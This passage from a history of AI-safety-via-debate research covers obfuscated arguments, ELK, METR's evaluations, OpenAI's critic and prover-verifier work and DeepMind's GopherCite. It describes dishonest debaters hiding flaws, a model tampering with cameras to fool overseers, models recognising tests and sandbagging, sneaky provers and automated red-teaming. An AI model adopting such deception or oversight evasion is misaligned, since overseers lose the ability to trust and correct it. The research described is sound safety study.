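The honest debater could still win by persuading the judge that any flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find. The opponent's failure to find one would then count in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano gave three reasons why this might not work. Flaws in the honest argument might be hard to find. The honest debater might not know whether they are. Or the debater might know from long experience that they are easy to find, but be unable to convey that experience to the judge.

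### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself, the correct answer is yes.

The honest debater runs a primality test, T, which reports that the number is not prime. To show that T is reliable, the debater gives a proof in two steps: a lemma L is true, and L implies that T is always right when it reports that a number is not prime.

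The dishonest debater picks a number X and also makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If both were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. (The example works best if the debaters consider only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, where exactly one of its two factors lies. Barnes and Christiano did not set this limit, but without it the honest debater could pick out a false claim at once, because the other factor must be above the square root.)

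To object to the right claim, the honest debater would have to know which side of X the factor is on. A debater who could always tell could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times, until a single number was left. In the prime-counting example, Bob could always pick the right half only because he had unlimited computing power. A real debater knows from the primality test only that one of the two claims must be wrong.

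The dishonest debater can likewise answer that the proof about T must contain a mistake that is too hard to locate. If the debaters keep splitting either argument into smaller claims, they reach a statement that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is always true in the honest proof, and in the dishonest argument it is false only in the rare case where the debaters have reached the actual factor.

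The judge could tell an honest proof from an obfuscated argument by checking enough steps of the honest proof to be confident that none is wrong. But that much computation would make the debate unnecessary, because both debaters could write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test should be much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof, while failing to find factors is very weak evidence that there are none. The honest debater could probably explain this to a judge, and the rules could forbid arguments like the dishonest one. Barnes made the same point to Filan in 2021, adding that the proof would not be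 very long. The example would be more worrying if the false argument looked like an ordinary proof, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### A false claim split into 1,024 parts

A second construction, in formal logic, shows how well a dishonest debater can hide a single flaw. The statement "P ⇒ Q" ("P implies Q") is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as either player can tell, and makes two claims:

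- A
- A ⇒ F

A and A ⇒ F can't both be true, because F would then follow, and F is false. They can't both be false either, because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false. So exactly one of them is false.

The debater now has to support both claims. To support A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, the debater picks an uncertain statement C and claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Only one of these four claims is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

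| If the facts are | the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

The four cases are equally likely, so the honest debater has a one in four chance of guessing which claim to attack.

The dishonest debater can split any later claim X in the same way, by picking an uncertain statement B and claiming B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both new claims are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false. Each level has twice as many claims as the one before, but still only one false claim.

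The claims have this awkward form to avoid adding unnecessary flaws to the argument. A dishonest debater could support X more naturally by claiming B and B ⇒ X, but if X were true and B false, the opponent would have an extra flaw to find.

After ten levels, the argument ends in 2^10, or 1,024, claims, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. A judge who checks 100 different claims still has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a judge would have to check 512 to have an even chance of finding it. After twenty levels, there are more than a million claims.

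Letting the honest debater choose which claims to examine does not help, because the debater doesn't know which of the uncertain statements are true. Reaching the flaw takes ten correct choices, and a debater who guesses makes all ten correctly with probability 1/1,024, which is no better than checking a claim at random. If debaters must give up part of their score each time they choose where the debate goes, the honest debater would usually give up points ten times, arrive at a true claim and lose.

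The construction needs only statements that neither debater knows to be true or false. But a claim such as (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A would sound strange in an ordinary debate, and a judge could learn to distrust it. The problem's practical importance depends on whether a dishonest debater can do the same thing in natural-sounding language.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for constructing an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the wrong answer easier to defend. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of these two claims.

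The team's rules had both players answer a debater's later questions as though that debater's earlier answers were correct, so a false answer gave the debater a false assumption to build on. At each step, the debater either ends up defending something true, which is easy, or gains another false assumption. With enough false assumptions, the debater can defend almost anything.

The team believed it could build such arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying. It published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree with a question at the top, followed by an honest and a dishonest answer. Below are subquestions whose dishonest answers are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. In one tree, for example, two "yes" answers are supposed to show that something speeds up. A tree is flawed if some answer does not follow from the ones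 below it, or if a dishonest answer at the bottom is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except to read every entry. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

They also looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but two candidates turned up in honest arguments as well. The first was that the argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. Honest debaters often have to depart from their own reasoning too, because an expert uses shortcuts that a layperson won't accept without a long justification. The second was that the argument is long and fails if any one step fails. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments and found that they were also like this. One already had about 30 entries when less than half of it was written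 out, and an error in any of a large number of them could have undermined the conclusion.

The honest arguments also required very fine judgements. By this time the debaters could state probabilities instead of calling a claim true or false. Rewarding whichever debater was closer would have encouraged overconfidence, because when a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98% of cases. The team therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the correct probability. But at the bottom of the honest arguments, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

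The judges in these experiments were screened for careful reasoning. The team had first recruited judges through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, and got poor judgements. It then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

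Even so, the physics trees are weak evidence. They cover only a few questions, and the people who wrote them also judged that their flaws were hard to find. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The same reader pointed out that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater's knowledge of physics had not narrowed the search for the flaw at all, though another physicist might have done better.

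Barnes told Filan in an interview that her team had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that people could probably become good at making them with practice. The team had not shown this in a robust experiment, and she did not think other people should necessarily believe it. She could imagine an expert noticing that an argument about mechanics looked "a bit fishy" because it avoided energy, which usually makes such problems simpler. She did not know quantum physics and would have no idea which arguments in that field were suspicious, and a lay judge is in that position for every subject.

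She wanted someone to run a proper experiment, but thought a reassuring result with people might not mean much. People don't normally think in obfuscated arguments and may be bad at inventing them, whereas a system trained to win debates could become very good at it.

### From PSPACE down to MA

The PSPACE and NEXP results both assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody on the team expected real debaters to have. The team hoped that a trained model would have internal concepts that let it solve problems whose full justification, in language people understand, would be exponentially long. In a debate, the model would spell out only the parts that its opponent challenged.

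By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought this hope had been "overly optimistic". They argued that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. In terms of complexity classes, debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a powerful prover who may be lying, and he sends Arthur a single proof. Arthur has polynomial time and can flip coins to decide what to check. A problem is in MA if Merlin can convince Arthur of every true claim with high probability, and Arthur rejects any proof of a false claim with high probability. MA is similar to NP, but with a checker that can use randomness. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and many theorists suspect that it equals NP.

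In the 2018 theorem, debate can solve problems beyond NP because the second debater always knows which part of an argument to attack. A second debater who has no idea where the flaw is does no better than picking a part at random. The debate is then equivalent to a Merlin-Arthur protocol, in which one player writes an argument and a verifier checks random parts of it.

Barnes told Filan that this equivalence is fairly straightforward if every step of an argument must hold, but less clear if the argument offers alternatives, any one of which would be enough. She had tried to prove the general case, found it "a bit of a headache" and more or less given up. She was also not sure that the team had got everything right. The limit was therefore the researchers' considered view, but they had not fully proved it.

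Even with this limit, debate could check some arguments that are too large for a person to understand. These arguments would have to be either small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust, meaning that the conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If a conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the steps were false, 44 random checks would catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time, however long the argument was. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust.

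Their reason was that experts know much more than they can justify to a layperson. An expert's sophisticated concepts and trained sense of how to approach a problem may justify 90% confidence in an answer. Writing out an argument that supports the same confidence, with every step clear to an outsider, could take far too long. The expert's concepts may also help little in checking such an argument, because it breaks the problem down in a way the expert never would. The same could happen with an AI system that has learned useful concepts of its own.

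### What was already known

Irving and colleagues had raised the general problem years earlier. They listed the assumption of unlimited computing power among the shortcomings of their 2018 theory and asked for more refined models. They also described a case that resembles an obfuscated argument, in which two systems debate the outcome of a long simulation where chance affects every step. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The theorem still covers this case if the debaters fix all the random events in advance, but the researchers thought that practical systems probably couldn't learn to play that version of the game.

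Barnes and Christiano claimed as new only their observation that, when people debated in ordinary language, a dishonest debater could often make the debate intractable on purpose and make this hard to distinguish from honest play. This weakened the hope that intractable debates would be confined to special topics such as factoring or chaotic simulations. If a dishonest debater can create one on almost any topic, training with debate could teach systems to do so, because the tactic would win.

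### Objections from readers

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text, and the honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. The method therefore reaches the complexity class MA, not PSPACE, because the work grows with the length of the argument. The original hope was that a short debate could settle an exponentially long argument. They added that debate would probably run much like this in practice.

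The reader who had asked about other experts suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The team thought this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could win. A physicist who has solved many similar problems might be suspicious because one approach feels messy and another clean. That may be a good reason, but it is hard to defend to someone who has not solved those problems. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even if every expert finds it suspicious, as long as none of them can explain why to the judge.

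Another reader asked how the problem affects amplification. The equivalent there is a split of the question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. Such a split may lead to a wrong final answer, and people may be unable to tell it from a good split without going through every subquestion. This mattered to Barnes and Christiano because it meant they could not avoid the problem by switching from debate to amplification.

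### Learning the prior

The team distinguished between what a model knows from reasoning step by step and what it knows from learning patterns in data. Debate is designed to check reasoning. Suppose a debater says that energy arguments usually work better than force arguments for a certain kind of problem, and knows this only from having seen many such problems. In principle, the debater could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and let the opponent challenge either figure. But an efficient model doesn't store how well each rule it learned worked on each example, so neither debater could argue competently about those figures.

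Christiano had already proposed a way to handle this kind of knowledge in *Learning the prior* (July 2020), five months before the post on obfuscated arguments. A neural network trained on one set of examples may behave unpredictably on another. Its behaviour on new examples depends on its implicit prior, meaning which explanations it favours when several fit the data equally well. Christiano wanted to replace the network's prior with a human one.

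Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained the idea with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. A network could learn that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, or that any picture with many white pixels in the lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the second fails on a husky on grass.

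Imitative generalisation instead searches for a set of written instructions, Z, that people can use to label the photographs. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Here Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they look at the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that people who trust the instructions would give photograph x its correct label y, and the sum runs over all the training photographs. The two rules about huskies have the same sum, but people find the one about wolf-like dogs much more plausible, so it scores higher overall.

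People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate those labels. The network trains on the same kind of photographs it will later label, so people don't have to rely on how it would generalise from snow to grass.

For harder subjects, Z might be as large as a library and contain everything a model could have learned from its data. People could not read it all, so they would use debate or amplification to consult it. Two debaters who disagreed about energy and force arguments could then look them up in Z instead of going back over all the data. Debate would still be useful as one part of a larger system.

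Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and it had serious gaps. Searching through long texts for the best one, Z, is very difficult. Words may also be a poor way to record what a network knows about images or protein folding. The search might even settle on instructions that tell people to copy the output of a large neural network, which would recreate the original problem. One alternative was to make Z a neural network with notes explaining what each part does, but this would require much better ways to understand how networks work internally.

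In July 2020, Christiano wrote that he knew of no obstacle that might defeat debate and amplification, though a great deal of work remained. In December, he and Barnes wrote that supervising systems that make important decisions would require either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws or a way to trust what models learn from data. They were working on the second, and thought that machine learning experiments or theory would probably teach them more about it than further experiments with human debaters.

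In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that she was doing miscellaneous work on safety strategy at OpenAI and a few small experiments related to imitative generalisation. She said the team had become convinced enough of the limitation to move on, although the work behind it was "really not very solid".

She said that she mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with debate itself, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They expected to use something closer to amplification, and studied debate because it was easier to think about and needed only two debaters and a judge, while testing amplification might take 30 people for a single question. A dishonest strategy that won debates would point to a similar problem in amplification. She thought Irving was more inclined to believe that developers would end up training systems with something like debate.

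## How OpenAI's debate group broke up, 2019 to 2024

Irving had already left OpenAI when Barnes and Christiano published the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020. Within about two years, Barnes and Christiano had also left, along with Amodei, who was the third author of the 2018 proposal, and Askell, who had joined Irving in arguing for human experiments.

In the table, "documented" means the person has publicly explained the move. "Sequence only" means the order of events is clear but the reason for the move is not.

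| Person | Left OpenAI | Went to | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Around the end of 2019 | DeepMind | Sequence only |
| Dario Amodei | December 2020 | Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 | Documented |
| Amanda Askell | By 2021 | Anthropic | Sequence only |
| Paul Christiano | Early 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Documented |
| Beth Barnes | Between April 2021 and 2022 | ARC's evaluations project, later METR | Sequence only |

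### What they said about leaving

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving recalls leading the Reflection team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind, where he continued to work on debate. He explains at length why he left DeepMind for the British government in April 2024, but does not say why he left OpenAI.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group who founded Anthropic believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that this would not make them safe without separate work on alignment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he added that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. These reasons for starting a new company do not concern debate, which Anthropic continued to research. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on that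 later research, describes it as a fork of the 2018 proposal and credits Irving, Askell and Barnes.

Christiano has given the fullest explanation for leaving. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said he left largely to work on theory. He had always expected to return to it, and probably would have done so sooner if he had not had to manage the alignment team after Irving left. He also had less to gain by staying because many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had gone. In 2023 he told TIME that the founding of Anthropic had affected the timing and that he had thought a little about influencing policy from outside, but that wanting to return to theory was "definitely the biggest thing".

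Barnes has written about the terms on which she left, though not about her reasons. She signed a general release that barred her from disparaging OpenAI, and OpenAI later told her by email that it would free her from that clause. She did not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. But she thought many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise laboratories openly, mainly because of confidentiality agreements and the informal power laboratories hold over their colleagues. If someone left without giving a public reason, that is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaint.

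Long Ouyang, the fourth main researcher on the human experiments, stayed at OpenAI and worked on InstructGPT, the RLHF model that preceded ChatGPT. Of the seven people on the Reflection team at the end of 2020, four still worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic.

### Christiano looks for the worst case

In April 2021, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that he was now working full time on ARC, a new non-profit. He had described how he works a little earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives its developers and resists correction. If he can, he rejects the method, even if the story is unlikely, and looks for another. He estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method that survives this test.

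Debate fails this test, along with amplification and every other scheme in which AI assistants help a person judge. Suppose a company trains a model to predict what its cameras will show. To predict well, the model learns about things outside the cameras' view, such as what code is running on a computer in the building. Training produced this knowledge through an enormous search. The finished model can't repeat the search while it answers a question, and it hasn't memorised the intermediate steps. So if one debater claims that a plan would tamper with the computer, the debaters can't break the evidence for that claim into pieces the judge can check.

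A company that refuses to rely on such predictions will lose to competitors that do. But if it relies on them, it may approve a plan because the predicted video looks good, even though the plan achieves this only by hacking the cameras.

This is a more severe version of the problem Barnes and Christiano had encountered with expert knowledge in physics. They had hoped to solve it with imitative generalisation, the search for plausible written instructions that predict the data, but Christiano had now thought of a way that this could fail too. The instructions might describe the world entirely in terms of atoms and already predict every frame of video. Adding a passage that explains which atoms make up a person would not improve any prediction, and it would make the instructions longer and so less plausible. The search would therefore leave it out, although people need it to understand what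 is going on.

The first version of the story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot fully simulate a world that includes it. Christiano thought the problem would remain even if the model used concepts that were merely simpler than ours or alien to us.

When asked in the AMA which safety techniques laboratories would use if dangerously capable AI arrived unexpectedly soon, Christiano named RLHF with the best evaluations available. He expected lessons from discussions of debate and amplification to help moderately in using AI systems for those evaluations. On this view, debate might improve the supervision of real models for some time, even though nobody could rely on it in the worst case.

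### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. ELK is also the name of the problem it describes: how to train a model to report facts that it "knows" in the sense that it uses them to make its predictions, such as the fact that someone has tampered with a camera.

The report's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens, and the forecast video would still appear to show the diamond in place. The developers therefore add a second model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people can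 be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would score perfectly in that training. One translates the predictor's information into words. The other simulates a person watching the video and reports what that person would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right, as in every training case, but for the photograph the first answers no and the second answers yes. Since the developers can't label cases in which they would be fooled themselves, they need some other reason to expect training to produce the first reporter. Simulating a person may even be easier to learn if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones.

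ELK addresses the question debate had left open by changing the model's task. An honest debater must justify a claim to a judge who knows less, and obfuscated arguments work because a justification can be too long to check. In ELK, a reporter only has to say what the model already believes. But the judge then has to trust the answer without an argument for it, so all the difficulty shifts to training the reporter.

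ARC considered using AI assistants, including debaters, to improve people's understanding until they could label the hard cases correctly. But it objected that training may produce knowledge about the world far more efficiently than any investigation people could follow, even with help. People would then be unable to acquire some of that knowledge.

This argument concerns the worst case and does not show how often real models hold knowledge of this kind. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk whose abstract appears in Gerlach, Christiano argued that a solution would provide much of what safe deployment requires even if it covered only straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to explain it to a person.

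In November 2022 he proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a method that would avoid the need for a reporter. Developers would look for an explanation of why the model predicts an intact diamond in ordinary, trusted cases. They would raise an alarm whenever the model made the same prediction for a different internal reason, as it would with the photograph. The judge would learn that something unusual had happened, but not what it was.

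### From ARC to OpenAI's board

Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he remains an adviser. Introducing a series of lectures by Christiano in 2026, Rob Wiblin said Christiano's main job was again leading ARC, and described ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. In the lectures, Christiano called the existing fixes promising but partial and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

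In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that governs safety and security across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but according to the Foundation he is a non-voting observer there. The Foundation cited his work on RLHF and did not mention debate. In his government post, he must stay out of model evaluations and all matters that concern OpenAI.

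### Barnes turns to measurement

Barnes began to move towards measurement before she left OpenAI. She evaluated scalable oversight methods there and tested code-writing models for signs of misalignment before their release, according to METR's short biography, *Beth Barnes*. In 2021 she offered, in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, to fund other people to measure alignment in existing large models. She thought a model's overall alignment would be hard to measure, but that researchers could find clear examples of misalignment fairly easily and quantify some of them. William Saunders, who would soon lead OpenAI's work on critiques, offered to advise applicants.

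In 2022 she started ARC Evals with Christiano, according to the interviewer in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. ARC Evals became a separate organization, METR, in December 2023. METR's page *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former adviser and board member, so two of the main researchers on debate worked together again for a time, on a different problem.

METR tests what AI systems can do. In AXRP's *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes told Filan that METR was concentrating on tasks that would take a research engineer at a leading laboratory a day or a few days. Models that could do such work might speed up AI research so much that other dangers would follow quickly. METR also cared about whether a model could acquire computers and money and keep copies of itself running. Tests give little assurance about a model that can do this, because it could put far more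 effort into developing its own abilities than the testers did.

She said the main obstacle was the lack of a good scale. A step near the bottom should mean the same as a step near the top, so that researchers can extend a trend towards a dangerous level. Candidates included the time a person takes to do a task and the cost of hiring someone to do it.

None of this depends on whether debate works. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, and METR's tasks must have solutions that the testers can check, while debate is meant for tasks whose solutions they can't check. A laboratory could still use a good test to learn when it needs better supervision than it has.

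Measuring models also runs into a version of debate's original problem as they become more capable. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that a model which reasons at length before answering could recognise a test and deliberately do a mediocre job, though she didn't think this was likely at the time. If the testers can't see or trust that reasoning, the test offers little protection, because they can't use the score to distinguish a weak model from a dangerous one that is hiding its strength.

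Barnes has also become more hopeful about debate itself. In a later comment on obfuscated arguments, she suggested that a dishonest debater might be able to build them only in certain circumstances, which researchers might learn to recognise. The debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, because a large invented story tends to contradict itself. She presented this as an instinct and suggested exploring it by trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test.

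### Critics without opponents

Jan Leike came to OpenAI from DeepMind in early 2021 and took over the alignment team. At DeepMind he had proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, use those assistants to help judge harder tasks, and train the next assistants on the results. This method is closer to amplification than to debate.

The team's first major result was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), which Ouyang co-wrote. People had written questions about short passages, and models wrote summaries that answered them. Another model, trained on examples of human criticism, pointed out flaws in the summaries. Evaluators who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The criticisms also helped evaluators find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead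 them.

One side answered and the other objected, as in the opening of a debate, but nobody then defended the answer, so the evaluator had to decide alone whether the objection was sound. Unlike debate, the setup was not a zero-sum game, because the critic was trained to imitate people and was not rewarded for beating an opponent.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could state the flaw. Even large models seemed to recognise flaws that they did not state. This gap is a small, measurable case of latent knowledge, and it matters for debate because a debater must be able to state a flaw to use it against its opponent.

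In August 2022 OpenAI published its plan, *Our approach to alignment research*. It listed debate and amplification among the techniques that might help people evaluate hard tasks, but its main direction was recursive reward modelling. Its larger aim was to build AI systems that could do alignment research themselves, which OpenAI argued is much easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with AI assistance. Debate rests on a similar assumption, that judging is easier than arguing, but in OpenAI's plan the evaluator's AI assistant had no opponent with an incentive to challenge it. Rob Bensinger, writing for the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, described the approach as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They disagreed with it but praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all.

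Few people were available to carry it out. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven researchers, in a company of about 400.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a much larger effort called Superalignment. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The programme included AI-assisted evaluation and research on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

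The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns and colleagues, December 2023), belongs to the second part. The team trained GPT-4 on error-filled labels from a small model of roughly GPT-2's ability. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 did much better than the small model on language tasks and reached about the level of GPT-3.5, apparently by drawing on what it had already learned instead of copying all the errors. The method worked much less well for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

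This experiment shares only a weak supervisor with debate. It has no critic or adversary, and nobody gives the supervisor an argument. Burns and colleagues hoped to bring out knowledge the strong model already had, which makes their work closer to ELK. But a model can also learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, just as ARC's reporter can learn to say what a person would believe.

Two projects from the same group of researchers came closer to debate, and OpenAI published both in the summer of 2024. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. To give it known errors to find, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them as if they had just found them. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the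 time. CriticGPT also invented bugs, though people working with it reported fewer false ones than it did alone. In a debate, the model that wrote the code would have had a reason to expose invented bugs, but CriticGPT had no opponent. OpenAI said it was starting to provide similar models to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF, which would bring one component of debate, an AI critic that helps the judge, into production training.

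*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) again used an adversarial model. A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, using the true answers. Over several rounds of this process, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check in limited time, although no person had taken part in the training.

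Like debate, the game has an honest side, a dishonest side and a weaker judge. But the verifier reads each solution separately and the two provers never respond to each other, so the helpful prover can't point out the wrong step in the sneaky prover's solution. Training the verifier also requires known correct answers, so the method can't yet be used on questions that people can't answer themselves.

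Training the helpful prover to write solutions that were easier to check improved its accuracy only about half as much as training a model purely to be correct. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that laboratories would pass over safer methods that produced weaker systems. This result measured such a loss of accuracy, though only for one method on easy problems.

The team no longer existed when these papers appeared. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20%. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue work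 on scalable oversight. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over responsibility for alignment research, followed him there in August.

### Departures or results

Barnes attributed the turn away from experiments with human debaters in December 2020 to the obfuscated arguments problem. She and Christiano were both still at OpenAI then, and she was still there four months later, so her departure can't have been the cause. Christiano's account fits hers. Asked in the AMA what he was proudest of, he included reaching "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then starting the research he was doing at the time.

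Staff changes also seem to have contributed to the breakup. Irving, who Barnes thought was more inclined than she was to expect training by debate, had left about a year before the obfuscated arguments result appeared. His departure put the team under a manager who already wanted to return to theory. Irving knew about the obfuscated arguments problem and kept working on debate at DeepMind, so the result did not force everyone who understood it to stop.

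The result therefore explains the end of the human experiments better than the departures do, but it explains less well why OpenAI never returned to full debate. By 2022 language models could write useful criticism, so researchers no longer needed physicists to play the part of the models, and more than half of the old Reflection team was still at the company. Leike's team chose to build critics and then to study generalisation. OpenAI's 2022 plan listed debate as an option and gave no reason for preferring recursive reward modelling. The change of leader may explain the choice, since the new leader had helped invent recursive reward modelling, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

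## DeepMind's work on debate, 2020 to 2025

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment team. The company was training large language models, first Gopher and then Chinchilla, so his team could start building parts of a debate system with models instead of people.

In *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Filan first asked Irving what had happened to debate. Irving said he was still building towards it, but had not yet put together the full system with long arguments over many rounds. He was fairly confident that future models would criticise their own answers, but less sure what else a working scheme would need. He thought most of the big questions about debate were still open.

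### Evidence the judge can check

A debate is supposed to end at a claim the judge can check. Irving thought the facts every judge knows are too few to settle most interesting questions, so his team trained GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations. Given a factual question, it runs a Google search, reads a page, and gives a short answer with a passage copied word for word from it. A person judges whether the passage supports the answer, and the model learns from these judgements through RLHF.

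People found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on one standard set of questions, and 67% of the time on part of ELI5, a harder set. When the model could decline a third of the ELI5 questions, people found 80% of its remaining answers plausible and supported. A supported answer can still be false, for example if the cited page is wrong. Irving thought this was rare but had no estimate.

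Filan objected that this training rewards a model for finding whatever evidence sounds best. Irving replied that one quotation was never meant to be enough. The plan was for models to give several quotations and for an opponent to answer with others, which would turn the task into a debate. Nat McAleese, who worked on GopherCite with Irving, later led OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT.

The team also used one copy of Gopher to attack another. The attacker wrote large numbers of questions, and a classifier flagged the ones that drew offensive language or private information from the target. The team then trained the attacker on the questions that had worked. Irving called this a very primitive version of debate's self-play, because only the attacker was trained.

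In September 2022, a few months after the interview, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that cited evidence and had learned to follow a list of written rules. Raters could judge whether a reply broke a particular rule, which is easier than judging a whole conversation. Irving had told Filan that careful instructions for raters become too long to memorise, so he wanted models to quote the instruction that matters for the case at hand. Sparrow still had no opponent to choose which rule or evidence the rater should look at.

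By 2022 Irving had also come to think that judges should ask questions and say what they believed so far, rather than stay silent until the verdict as in the 2018 proposal. He expected this to emerge from training without a special rule, since finding out whether the judge had misunderstood something would help a debater win. Filan worried that a dishonest debater could use the judge's replies to manipulate them. Irving answered that he would not feel safe if his only protection against a malicious debater was that it did not know the judge well.

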